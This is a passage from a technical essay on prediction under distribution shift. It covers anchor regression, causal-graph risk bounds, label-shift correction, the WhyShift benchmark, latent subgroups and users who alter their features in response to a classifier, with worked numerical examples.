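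The term with γ' is the penalty for unseen directions. A shift in coffee changes fitness by an unknown amount α per unit and the prediction by b per unit, so the error grows with (α − b)². In the worst case, α has the opposite sign to b and the largest size allowed, 2, which gives (2 + |b|)². No choice of b makes this zero. Even a predictor that ignores coffee (b = 0) does not account for the change in fitness that coffee may cause, so its risk grows by 4 for each unit of γ'.

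In the X3 example, X1 tracks the label regardless of how X3 is generated, so dropping X3 keeps the error at 20% under every such shift. The linear example has no variable that tracks fitness in this way, so the best achievable risk increases without limit.

The best weight on coffee is

b = (1 − 2γ')/(1 + γ')

as long as this is positive, and zero otherwise. With no unseen shift it is 1, as in ordinary regression. It falls to 0.4 when γ' is 0.25, and reaches zero when γ' is one half. Beyond that point, using coffee improves predictions in the reference population by less than it could harm them elsewhere, because the true effect might run the other way.

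Kostin and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general. Above it, the best predictor gives no weight to any unseen direction in which the developer expects a shift. It can still use features that didn't shift in training if the developer is sure they won't shift later. Below the threshold, Kostin and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the best achievable risk, and this bound becomes exact as γ' approaches zero.

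### Why anchor regression can do as badly as ordinary regression

Anchor regression protects against larger versions of the shifts in its training data. In the example, its penalty changes the weight on vitamins but leaves the weight on coffee at 1, because no training population provides information about coffee shifts. Ordinary regression also gives coffee a weight of 1, so both methods have the same penalty of 9γ' for unseen shifts.

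The next table gives the worst-case robust risk when vitamin shifts may reach a mean square of 9, nine times the average in the pooled training data. Ordinary regression gives vitamins a weight of 1.5, and the other two predictors give them 1.1.

| Mean square of coffee shift (γ') | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Best predictor | Its weight on coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
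| 0.25 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 39.5 | 37.9 | 18.9 | 0 |

Without coffee shifts, anchor regression is optimal, and its risk is slightly more than half that of ordinary regression. The difference in risk stays at 1.6 as coffee shifts grow, so by the last row it is only 4% of the total risk. On a benchmark whose test populations shift mainly in new directions, the two methods would nearly tie, even though the theory of anchor regression is correct for the shifts it covers.

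This may partly explain why robust methods so often tie with ordinary training. Kostin and colleagues argue that invariance-based methods frequently fail because the objective used to evaluate them isn't known during training. However, their theorem shows this only for linear models, and the ties occurred on image benchmarks with neural networks.

If the two features are correlated, anchor regression can even do worse. Suppose the correlation between vitamins and coffee within each population is 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged. Ordinary regression then gives coffee a weight of 1.29. Anchor regression with a very large γ gives it 1.5, because coffee also serves as a proxy for the part of the vitamin relation that the penalty removes. This makes the predictor less sensitive to vitamin shifts but more sensitive to coffee shifts.

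### Simulated shifts and suppressed genes

To use the method on real data, a developer first estimates the seen directions from differences in the features' means and covariances. Estimated covariances are never exactly equal, so she must decide which differences are large enough to be real. Anchor regression or DRIG with a very large γ then gives the causal coefficients in those directions, and she minimises the sum of the three parts. Unlabelled cases from the new population help her choose γ and γ' because they show how much the features vary there, but they can't show how an unseen shift affects the label.

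Kostin and colleagues tested the resulting predictor on simulated data with 15 features. Six training populations had random shifts in their means relative to a seventh, the reference, which gave six seen directions. The simulation used the most harmful causal model among those that fit the training data.

When the new population shifted only in seen directions, the error of ordinary regression rose steadily with the size of the shift, while anchor regression and the new predictor levelled off. Kostin and colleagues then fixed the size of the seen shifts, γ, at 40 and added shifts in two unseen directions, raising their size, γ', from 0 to 2. Every method's error rose linearly, but much more steeply for ordinary and anchor regression than for the new predictor, which stayed close to the theoretical minimum. The test favoured the new predictor, because the predictor was given the true γ' and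 the simulation was built to produce the worst case it guards against.

A second experiment used gene activity measured in 162,751 single cells. Biologists had suppressed one gene at a time in some of the cells and left 10,691 untouched. Kostin and colleagues took 28 genes that are always active in untouched cells and predicted the activity of each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each of the 28 prediction tasks therefore had three features that an experimenter could disturb one at a time.

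For each task, the researchers trained on the untouched cells plus 20 cells in which one of the three feature genes had been suppressed. Unseen interventions, which suppressed one of the other two genes, made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test cells, and the rest came from the intervention seen in training. With three possible training interventions and four test mixtures, there were 12 set-ups per task and 336 in all. They also varied the strength of the shift by testing first on the 10% of disturbed cells most similar to untouched ones, then on progressively larger shares, up to 90%.

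The ranking of the methods depended on what share of the test cells came from unseen interventions. When none did, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Once a third did, both did worse than ordinary regression, and the new predictor did better than all of them. Its lead grew as that share increased. As the shifts became stronger, the errors of the older invariance-based methods rose considerably, while the new predictor's error remained fairly stable.

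This result is more persuasive than the simulation because the interventions are real and gene activity may not follow a linear model, but it comes from only one dataset. The experiment also set γ to 50 for anchor regression, DRIG and the new predictor. With a γ closer to 1, anchor regression would have been closer to ordinary regression and would have trailed it by less when the interventions were new. A developer who expects mostly unfamiliar shifts therefore has a reason to keep γ moderate, even if she doesn't adopt the new method.

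### Bounds from a causal graph

These results are for numerical labels, linear predictors and squared error. Kostin and colleagues leave classification to future work. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) takes a different approach that covers classifiers. It requires a causal graph but assumes no particular equations.

The developer draws the graph and marks each variable whose mechanism might differ between a training population and the new one. Hidden common causes are allowed if the graph includes them. She doesn't have to know how a mechanism will change. If she is unsure whether it will, she can mark the variable, and the bound remains valid but becomes looser.

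A classifier's risk in the new population is called transportable if the graph and the training data together determine it. Otherwise, the risk can take a range of values, and partial transportability means finding the highest risk in any causal model that agrees with both the graph and the training data.

Searching through every possible causal model reduces to a finite problem when each variable has only a few possible values. If X and Y are both 0 or 1 and X causes Y, Y can respond to X in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite. However complicated the hidden variables are, they affect only how common each response is and how it goes together with the value of X. Two values of X and four responses give eight combinations, so eight probabilities describe the whole model. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that maximising the risk over such probabilities gives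 its exact upper limit. The maximisation requires each training population's model to reproduce that population's data, and unmarked mechanisms to be the same in the new population.

For larger problems, they replace the list of probabilities with neural networks. They also save work by learning parts of the model directly from any training population that shares those parts with the new population. For example, if one training hospital has the same disease mechanism as the new hospital and another has the same scanners, they can learn one part from each. They then have to search only over the parts that can't be learned from any training population.

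One simulation has ten binary causes. The label is 1 if an odd number of them are present, except that a hidden factor reverses it in 20% of cases. A feature W records the hidden factor almost perfectly in training. Another feature, Z, equals the label 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms for the causes and for W may change.

| Rule | Error in training population 1 | Error in training population 2 | Error in one new population |
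|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The rule that is most accurate in training is the least accurate in the new population, and a rule based on Z, an effect of the label, does better there than one based on all ten causes. Jalaldoust and colleagues searched for the worst population that the graph allows and found an error of about 90% for the first rule and about 5% for the rule based on Z.

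Both figures seem too low. The example's equations allow W to record the hidden factor backwards, which would make the first rule wrong every time. W could also differ from the label in every case, which would make Z wrong 10% of the time. The ranking doesn't change, because Z would still be far safer than the causes alone. The theorem's limit is exact only if the search finds the true maximum. A search that stops early reports a risk that is too low, which is the dangerous kind of mistake in a safety guarantee.

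A medical simulation in the paper shows how the bound could guide the choice of features. The task is to predict Alzheimer's disease at a hospital that has supplied no data. The available features are blood pressure, treatments for hypertension and depression, and a symptom of the disease. The mechanism that determines blood pressure may differ at the new hospital. In the worst case, predictors that used blood pressure did no better than chance, while one that used only the symptom did better.

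### Training against the worst population found so far

The same search can produce a classifier. Jalaldoust and colleagues begin with any classifier, find the population where it performs worst among those the graph and the data allow, and generate artificial cases from that population. They then use group DRO to fit a classifier to all the populations found so far, and search again. They stop when the classifier does hardly worse on the newest population than on the earlier ones. With unlimited data, the final classifier has the smallest worst-case risk of any classifier, given the graph.

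On the coloured digits, the graph marks only the mechanism that assigns colours. The first artificial population happened to link green with the label 1, so the next classifier relied on colour and had a worst-case error close to 100%. The search then produced a population in which red was linked to the label 1. A classifier fitted to both populations could gain nothing from colour and had to use the shape of the digit, which gave a worst-case error of about 25%.

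| Training method | Worst-case error if colours may change arbitrarily |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% |
| Group DRO on the training populations | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| Training against the populations found by the search | 25% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 25% |

Group DRO is in effect used twice here, once on the real training populations and once as part of the new method, and the large difference between the two results comes from the populations it receives. The comparison isn't fair, as Jalaldoust and colleagues point out, because only their method uses the knowledge that colour might change. A developer who knows that can simply remove the colour. The method is more useful where the unstable part can't be removed so easily, or where several mechanisms may change together.

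The graph also settles the question about X3, but only by assumption. If the developer leaves X3 unmarked, its error in the new population is 15%. If she marks it, the method will drop it, because the graph sets no limit on how X3 can change and the worst case therefore includes populations in which X3 never agrees with the label.

### Drawing the set too small or too large

The developer can misjudge which shifts are possible, whichever method she uses. The X3 example compares the harm from an intervention set that is too large with the harm from one that is too small.

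| X3's agreement rate if it falls | Cost of dropping X3 if it doesn't fall | Cost of keeping X3 if it falls | Chance of a fall above which dropping is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 points | 5 points | 1 in 2 |
| 50% | 5 points | 30 points | 1 in 7 |
| 10% | 5 points | 70 points | 1 in 15 |

The last column is for a developer who wants the lowest average error. Using it requires a rough guess at the chance of a fall, which the training data can't supply, but it can make a disagreement easier to resolve. Someone who thinks X3 has a 1 in 50 chance of becoming useless should keep it, and someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 3 should not.

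In the linear model, the harm from choosing too large a set of possible shifts is less obvious. Suppose coffee shifts have a mean square of 1, so that ignoring coffee gives the best guarantee. The table shows how much risk each choice adds, compared with the reference population, for different true effects of coffee.

| True effect of coffee on fitness | Added risk if the predictor uses coffee (b = 1) | Added risk if it ignores coffee (b = 0) |
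|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |

Ignoring coffee is better only if coffee harms fitness, even though people who drink more of it are fitter. Larger shifts loosen this condition somewhat, but even for very large ones, the true effect would have to be less than half the regression coefficient for ignoring coffee to be better. The guarantee is correct, but it protects mainly against models in which a hidden link masks or reverses the effect. A developer with good reason to rule those models out, perhaps from a trial, can use a smaller set of models and keep the feature. The limit C can't be used to encode this knowledge, because it restricts only the size of an effect and not its sign.

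The size of the set also depends on whether several features can fail together. Suppose a developer has five features like X3, each matching the label 85% of the time and independent of the others given the label. A majority vote has an error of 2.7%. If any one feature becomes a coin toss, the error rises to 6.1%, and if one is always wrong, it rises to 11%. Both are well below the X1 rule's 20%. But if all five become coin tosses, the error is 50%.

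A set of shifts that allows any one feature to fail, but only one, therefore supports using all five, while a set that allows all of them to fail together supports using none. The second set is right if the features come from the same scanner, but probably far too cautious if they come from five unrelated sources. Marking individual features in a graph doesn't capture this difference, because the bound then allows every marked mechanism to change at once.

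A few labelled cases from the new population can settle some of these questions. They can help a developer decide whether to use a symptom that may have changed, as in the skin-cancer example of Kostin and colleagues, or whether to use X3. If she keeps X3 only when it agrees with the label in at least 14 of 20 new cases, she will wrongly drop it 2% of the time if its agreement rate is still 85%, and wrongly keep it 6% of the time if that rate has fallen to 50%.

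Before launch there are no such cases, but the developer can still choose where to collect more training data. Kostin and colleagues suggest using the most harmful model that fits the data to decide which intervention to observe next. In the coffee example, the developer would look for a population that drinks much more or much less coffee than the others. For X3, they would look for a hospital or website where something different determines X3. Data from one such population could rule out either model A or model B, which no amount of data from the existing populations can do.

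## Whether the same features predict a different label in a new population

Most guarantees for invariant features assume that the equation for the label stays the same in a new population. A vaccination campaign or a change in what users want can break this assumption, even if the feature itself works as before.

In the two-feature example, suppose the base rate falls from 50% to 10% and X1 still agrees with the label 80% of the time. Among 1,000 users, 100 now have the label, and the X1 rule flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the other 900. Only 31% of its flags (80 of 260) are correct, compared with 80% before. The rule still has an error of 20%, consistent with its worst-case guarantee, but a rule that never flags anyone would now have an error of 10%.

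### When only the base rate changes

If the developer knows the new base rate, Bayes' rule corrects the forecasts:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The base-rate odds fall from 1 in the old population to 1/9 in the new one. When X1 is 1, this lowers the odds from 4 to 0.44 and the forecast from 80% to 31%. When X1 is 0, the forecast falls from 20% to 2.7%. Correcting the forecasts for the new base rate halves the average log loss in the new population, from 0.50 to 0.25.

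The developer can estimate the new base rate p without any new labels. In the old population, X1 flagged 80% of the cases with the label and 20% of those without it. If these two rates still hold,

share of users flagged = 0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

The developer sees that X1 flags 26% of the new users, so p must be 10%. With more classes there are more equations, and their coefficients come from the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for cases of each true class.

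With 1,000 unlabelled users, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If X1 were right only 60% of the time, the margin would be about 15 points, because the share of flags would hardly depend on the base rate. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) treats the equations as constraints that allow for sampling error, which gives provably tighter confidence regions for the ratios of new to old base rates.

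The main alternative, maximum likelihood, corrects every forecast using the current guess at the base rate, takes the average corrected forecast as the next guess, and repeats. In the example, the guess starts at 50%, falls to 36%, 27% and 22%, and eventually settles at 10%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that this assumes reasonably accurate forecasts, a condition that later work rarely mentions. If an overconfident classifier gave forecasts of 95% and 5% where 80% and 20% were right, the procedure would settle at 23% instead of 10%.

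Both methods also assume label shift, so X1 must be as accurate as before. If its accuracy had fallen to 75%, it would flag 30% of users and the first method would estimate a base rate of 17%. A second feature can sometimes expose such a mistake. If X2 had reversed, so that q was 10%, it would equal 1 for 82% of the new users. The estimate from X2 alone would then be 90%, which contradicts the estimate of 10% from X1.

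### How often the relation itself changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called WhyShift to find out which kinds of shift occur in practice (*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, 2023). Three of its datasets come from the US census and are used to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, has recently moved house or has public health insurance. The other two concern the severity of road accidents and the length of taxi rides. They trained models on data from one state, city or year and tested them on data from another.

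*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a method for separating a change in the features from a change in the label given the features. The method compares the two populations on a shared mix of cases. It weights each type of case in proportion to pq/(p + q), where p and q are that type's shares in the two populations, so types that are rare in either population get little weight.

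In the pneumonia example, suppose older patients make up 60% of the second hospital's patients, compared with 30% at the first, and a new strain there doubles the risk at every age, to 20% for younger patients and 60% for older ones. Older patients then make up 44% of the shared mix. The table gives the Brier score of the first hospital's forecasts as the population changes in three steps.

| Age mix | Risk at each age | Brier score |
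|---|---|---|
| First hospital | First hospital | 0.126 |
| Shared | First hospital | 0.143 |
| Shared | Second hospital | 0.240 |
| Second hospital | Second hospital | 0.266 |

Only the middle step changes the label given the features. It accounts for 0.098 of the total rise of 0.140, or 70%.

Liu and colleagues applied this method to a standard model, an ensemble of decision trees called XGBoost. They chose seven settings to illustrate different kinds of shift:

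| Task and populations | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a change in the label given the features |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
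| Income in California, younger to older | 11.2 | 0% |

They created the last shift artificially, by sampling more people from one age group. In 87.2% of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, most of the fall came from a change in the label given the features (the figure is 80% in the paper's introduction). Such changes may be less common elsewhere, because these pairs all had large falls and most compared different places. On five popular datasets, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the largest demographic group, such as white men, also did nearly as well as possible on the smallest, such as non-white women.

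The benchmark compared 22 methods, with 200 configurations of each. DRO methods were competitive in three of the seven new populations and did worse in the others, and their results depended heavily on their configuration. Tree ensembles were accurate in six of the seven, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of other methods, so they probably fitted the original population better. Methods that reweight rare groups did no better than the tree ensemble they started from.

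In Puerto Rico, adding each person's proficiency in English as a feature helped most, reducing the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The researchers chose this feature because the largest changes affected college-educated people in jobs such as management and education, which suggested that language might matter. The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota. These results fit the idea of a hidden cause whose distribution changes between places. A developer therefore has to know something about the new population to choose the right feature.

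### Results since WhyShift

The WhyShift researchers object in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later version of their paper, that robust methods typically rely on structural assumptions that nobody has checked against data. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the census tests to 7,650 pairs of US states. They wrote out each person's record as text, used a language model to convert it into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make up for missing features.

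Among the pairs where one method was clearly best, their method won in 85% for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for public insurance. After further training on 32 labelled people from the new state, these rose to 86%, 86% and 56%. For insurance, this training improved performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs, where the old relation was most misleading. The version without this training also used 32 labelled people to choose its settings.

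Pretraining models on many tables hasn't eliminated the problem either. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several such models on three datasets and found that performance fell in new populations whatever data the models had learned from. It identifies label shift as the most relevant type, in line with an earlier benchmark of 15 tasks by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. The falls were often small, though. The largest average fall, among models pretrained on real tables, was about 0.019 in AUC.

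Robust training of pretrained tabular models still has mixed results. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts one such model, TabPFN, to improve accuracy for the group it classifies least accurately. This adaptation raised worst-group accuracy from 59% to 69% when the model was transferred from Michigan to Arizona, but lowered it from 72% to 66% in the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan.

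### Users who form the label differently

When the label is a user's own choice, the relation between features and label can change because users interpret the same information differently. Feder, Horowitz and colleagues (2022) study this in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, using recommendation systems where the classifier predicts whether a user will choose an item. In one of their examples, a shopper wants a vintage coat but can't tell from the description when the coat was made.

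Suppose a genuine vintage coat is worth 100 to a shopper and a modern copy is worth −50. At a shop where she thinks 60% of such coats are genuine, the expected value is 40, so she buys. At a shop where she thinks only 20% are genuine, the expected value is −20, so she doesn't. The coats' descriptions are identical, but her beliefs about the shop directly affect the label, which is whether she buys. A classifier trained on data from several shops may use other details of the coats to account for these differences, and fail at a new shop.

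The right invariance condition depends on how users reason. Some choose based on an item's description, while others think the item's value explains its description. As with the product and film reviews of Veitch and colleagues, predictions for the first type should have the same distribution in every environment. For the second type, this should be true among cases with the same choice. In a simulation of clothing sales with users of the second type, only the model trained with the second condition stayed accurate when the link between colour and choice reversed.

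Users can need different models even when the same condition is right for them. Believers think a recommendation follows from an item's attributes, while sceptics think the platform shows whichever attributes support the recommendation it wants to make. Feder and colleagues prove that the two types can have different best invariant predictors even if the same predictor is best for both in the training data. A recommendation may add stable information about one type's choices but only repeat an unstable attribute for the other.

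They simulated choices with one stable feature, one unstable feature, and a recommendation that is useful and stable only for believers. The stable feature alone gives 75% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in a new environment.

| Training | Sceptics | Believers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on either type or both | 50.0% | 75.1% |
| Invariant, on sceptics | 75.6% | 75.5% |
| Invariant, on believers | 52.5% | 85.2% |
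| Invariant, on both together | 64.6% | 78.1% |

A single invariant model did better than an ordinary model for both types, but worse than a separate model for each. The simulation reverses the causal direction that the paper's definitions give for each type, but the argument depends only on the types being different. When the researchers assigned up to a quarter of the users to the wrong type, separate models still did better than one ordinary model for everyone.

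All the choices in these experiments were simulated, so it remains unclear how much real users differ in this way. A service would also have to learn each user's type. Feder and colleagues suggest doing this by running experiments that change what users see, or by making a reasonable guess based on knowledge of the platform.

### Estimating the part that changes

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow the label's equation to change between environments and try to estimate the change from unlabelled data. They split the probability of each label y into two parts:

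P(Y = y given x, in environment e) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x))

The function ρ is the same in every environment, so the developer can learn it from the labelled training data. The function ψ may change, but it doesn't involve the label, so the developer can estimate it from the new population's features alone.

The pneumonia example shows where these functions could come from. Suppose pneumonia raises a blood marker, and the marker's average among ill and healthy patients of each age is the same in every hospital. Let π be the unknown chance of pneumonia at a given age in the new hospital. Two equations hold:

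average marker = (average if ill) × π + (average if healthy) × (1 − π)
1 = π + (1 − π)

Solving them gives

π = (average marker − average if healthy) / (average if ill − average if healthy)

The averages for ill and healthy patients come from the training hospitals and determine ρ. The overall average at each age, ψ, comes from the new hospital's unlabelled patients.

| Age group | Average if healthy | Average if ill | New hospital's average | Estimated risk |
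|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 10 | 50 | 12 | 5% |
| Older | 20 | 60 | 26 | 15% |

The risks in the training hospitals were 10% and 30%, so the method has detected that a vaccination campaign halved them. It applies the base-rate correction separately to each age group, so it would also work if the campaign had protected only the old or if the age mix had changed.

Goddard and Xiang prove that the split exists under these conditions:

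- With L classes, there are L − 1 features like the blood marker. Each is a direct effect of the label and works the same way in every environment.
- The averages of these features differ enough between classes for the equations to have one solution.
- The features in x include every other direct cause of the markers and nothing downstream of the label.

Hidden variables may affect the label as long as they don't affect the markers. If there are too few markers, the developer can assume a particular formula for the class probabilities instead, though the method was less accurate in simulations with only one marker.

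The first condition is strict. If the new hospital's laboratory kit added 4 to every reading, the estimated risk for younger patients would be 15% instead of 5%. The error would be even larger for a marker whose averages differed less between ill and healthy patients. Goddard and Xiang's bound on the test risk includes a term for such changes, but calculating it requires labels from the new population.

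Each patient's forecast also depends only on x, here her age, so a younger patient gets 5% whatever her marker reading is. A developer who knows the risk at each age could use Bayes' rule to take a patient's reading into account, because the conditions also fix the marker's whole distribution given age and illness. The classifier that Goddard and Xiang tested doesn't make this adjustment.

A developer who doesn't know the causal graph has to search for suitable markers and features. For each combination, the algorithm estimates the error in the new population and adds a penalty if the markers behave differently across the training environments. The error estimate assumes that the calculated probabilities are right, so a combination that gives confident but wrong predictions can score well unless the penalty rules it out. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number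 of features.

In simulations with two classes and one marker, the new method was right about 95% of the time, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and about 50% for stabilised regression, which looks for features with a stable relation to the label. Stabilised regression rarely found any such features because the simulation changed the label's equation, which violates its assumptions. The simulated markers also met the new method's conditions exactly.

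A second test used the light tunnel, the laboratory device on which Kühne and colleagues had tested the stable blanket. Classifiers had to predict whether the lamp's green light was low, medium or high. In each environment the experimenters drew most or all of the brightness values from one range, and the researchers trained on two environments and tested on the third. Ordinary classifiers reached at most about 50% accuracy when the test environment's range was low or high and 25% when it was medium, below the 33% expected from guessing. The neural-network version of the new method beat every alternative in all three cases.

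The tunnel experiment is better evidence than the simulation because a physical device produced the data. But none of the competing methods used the unlabelled test data. The experimenters changed how often each brightness occurred but not how brightness affected the sensors, so a simple base-rate correction might also have done well.

### Subgroups that nobody recorded

The relation between features and label can also change because the population contains a different mix of hidden subgroups. In the earlier example with groups A and B, X2 agrees with the label 90% of the time in A and 60% in B. If B becomes a larger share of the population and nobody records group membership, X2 becomes weaker evidence of the label. Correcting for the new mix of features or for the base rate, which hasn't changed, doesn't solve this.

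Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) show in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* that the best predictor for the new population can still be identified using unlabelled data from that population, provided the training data also include a proxy and a concept. A proxy is an indirect sign of the hidden subgroup, and a concept is an intermediate variable through which the features affect the label. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that data from several training populations can replace the concept.

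A simple case shows how several populations help. Take users with X1 = 0 and X2 = 1, whose chance of having the label is 69% in group A and 27% in group B. The proxy is whether a user's browser is set to English, which is true of 90% of group A and 20% of group B. The developer knows none of these four numbers and sees only this:

| Population | Browser in English | Have the label |
|---|---|---|
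| First training population | 76% | 61% |
| Second training population | 48% | 44% |
| New population | 34% | Unknown |

Both columns depend linearly on the share of group A. Between the training populations, the first column falls by 28 points and the second by 17. In the new population the first column falls by another 14 points, so the second should fall by about 8, to 36%. This is correct, because group A makes up 20% of these users in the new population.

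The calculation assumes that browser language indicates the group equally well everywhere and adds no information about the label once the group and the features are known. It also assumes that there are only two groups. With three, the points wouldn't have to lie on one line, and a proxy with two values couldn't distinguish all the possible mixes of groups.

*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) combines subgroups that can't be distinguished by the proxies into one class, and gives a condition on the training populations under which the best predictor can still be identified. Its method had a lower squared error than earlier methods on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including census records. Still, if browser settings are the proxy and two subgroups have the same settings, a change in their relative shares doesn't change the proxy.

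### What unlabelled data can't settle

A developer can learn about the label from unlabelled data only by assuming that some relation involving the label has stayed the same, such as the accuracy of X1, the effect of illness on a blood marker, or the link between a subgroup and its browser settings.

In the first example, X1 flags 26% of new users. If it is as accurate as before, the base rate is 10% and 31% of the flags are correct. But the base rate could be 50% if X1 now caught only 32% of the users with the label and still flagged 20% of the others. In that case, 62% of the flags would be correct. If X1 were the only feature, we couldn't tell these explanations apart from unlabelled data, however many users it included. Labelling 20 flagged users would usually be enough, because about 6 of the flags would be correct under the first explanation and about 12 under the second.

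A new definition of the label, like the one for sepsis, may not change the features. Only new labels or someone who knew about the change could then reveal it.

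## Whether users change their behaviour in response to the classifier

A classifier can change its own future population. Users may alter their features to get a prediction they prefer, and users who receive bad predictions may leave. Other changes in the population, such as those caused by a vaccination campaign or a new definition of sepsis, would happen whether or not anyone used a classifier.

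Suppose a platform uses the two-feature classifier to decide whose accounts to audit. If the classifier follows X2 and all users set X2 to 0, it flags nobody and misses every user who has the label, so its error is 50%. A classifier that follows X1 still has an error of 20%, as long as users can't change X1. If only a share r of users set X2 to 0 and the rest behave as before, the X2 rule's error is 10% + 40% × r, so the X1 rule is better once more than a quarter of users react.

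Kühne and colleagues describe how American credit applicants could raise their score by becoming an authorised user of someone else's well-maintained credit card account. Companies began selling strangers a nominal place on such accounts for $1,000 to $2,000, which improved the buyer's score without changing how reliably they repaid debts. Brevoort and colleagues estimated that being added to one such account moved 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category.

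FICO, which develops credit scores, announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore these accounts. After warnings that this might break a rule protecting spouses who share an account, it only reduced their weight. Ignoring them would have left overall accuracy about the same but made the score significantly less accurate for people with at most two accounts of their own. Removing a feature that some people manipulate can thus harm a small group for whom the model has little other data.

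### Who moves first and what each side knows

Kühne and colleagues model such cases as a prediction-intervention game. The developer first chooses a classifier using the training data. The users then examine or query the classifier and change some of their features. These changes propagate through the causal model, and the developer bears the resulting risk.

The developer knows the causal graph and which features users can change, but may not know what users want. Users can work out how each available change would serve their own objective. They can influence the label only through its causes. For example, if an insurer's classifier uses a car's colour and its safety features to predict claims, a driver can get a lower premium by choosing another colour or by installing safety features, but only the safety features make a claim less likely.

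The game has a single follower, who stands for all the users. One follower can represent them all because, if each user picks the best change to a feature given what she knows about herself, their choices together form a rule that turns users' circumstances into values of that feature. This is equivalent to one follower choosing that rule to replace the feature's equation.

Whatever the users choose, it is one of the interventions open to them, so

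risk after users react ≤ largest risk over all interventions open to them

The right-hand side is the worst-case risk from the earlier sections. A developer can calculate or minimise it without knowing the users' objective, and the stable blanket is the best choice under the same conditions as in those sections.

The bound can be too pessimistic, because most users don't want to cause errors. In the audit example, they set X2 to 0 but never to 1, so X2 = 1 remains as informative as before. A developer who knows this could flag users if either feature is 1:

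| Flag a user if | Error if nobody reacts | Error if a quarter react | Error if everybody reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 is 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| X1 is 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Either feature is 1 | 15% | 16% | 20% |

The last rule is never worse than the X1 rule here. But if a flag brought a benefit instead of an audit, all users would set X2 to 1, and the last rule would flag everybody and be wrong half the time. The X1 rule doesn't require guessing what users want.

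Kühne and colleagues illustrate the same point with squared error. A predictor that uses a feature users can manipulate has an error of 0.67 in the population that the users prefer and 1.33 in another that they could create but have no reason to. The stable blanket's error is 1 in both, so its worst-case error is lower, but its error in the population that users prefer is higher.

### Which users make the stable blanket the safer choice

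A cautious developer might use only the direct causes of the label, since users then can't change the prediction without changing something that affects the label. The stable blanket adds information from effects that users can't manipulate. Kühne and colleagues prove that, against two kinds of users, a classifier using the stable blanket does at least as well as one using only the direct causes.

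Some users want to make the developer's error as large as possible. In every population, a classifier that uses the stable blanket has a risk no higher than one that uses only the direct causes, so its largest risk across populations is no higher either.

The others want to raise or lower the average prediction, as loan applicants and drivers do. If a predictor gives the correct probability of the label given some invariant features, then in every population

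average prediction = average label

This holds for the direct causes and for the stable blanket, so users prefer the same interventions whichever of the two the developer uses. The stable blanket is at least as accurate in the resulting population. The equation also means that users can't lower the average prediction by pretending. For example, drivers as a group would get lower premiums only by making fewer claims.

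For other objectives the order can reverse. Suppose a health programme lowers the share of people who are ill from one half to one third, and includes a test that reveals who is ill. People want the average squared forecast of illness to be low, so they mind one forecast of 100% more than two of 50%. (The programme is an illustration; the paper states the example in symbols.)

| Predictor | Average squared forecast outside the programme | Average squared forecast inside | What people do | Brier score |
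|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause (membership) | 0.25 | 0.11 | Join | 0.22 |
| Stable blanket (membership and test) | 0.25 | 0.33 | Stay out | 0.25 |

The stable blanket would make no errors inside the programme, but its confident forecasts keep people from joining.

These results also assume that the developer knows the exact probabilities. When a classifier is fitted to limited data, users can move towards feature values where the fit is poor. In an experiment by Kühne and colleagues, a neural network simulating the users learned to do this. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 50,000 cases made the predictors based on the direct causes and the stable blanket steadier. The extra data didn't help the predictor that used every variable, because its problem was the manipulated effect.

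### A test in the light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues also played the game in the light tunnel. The label was whether the first of three infrared sensors read above a threshold. The features were the lamp's colour settings and the infrared and visible-light readings at the second and third positions.

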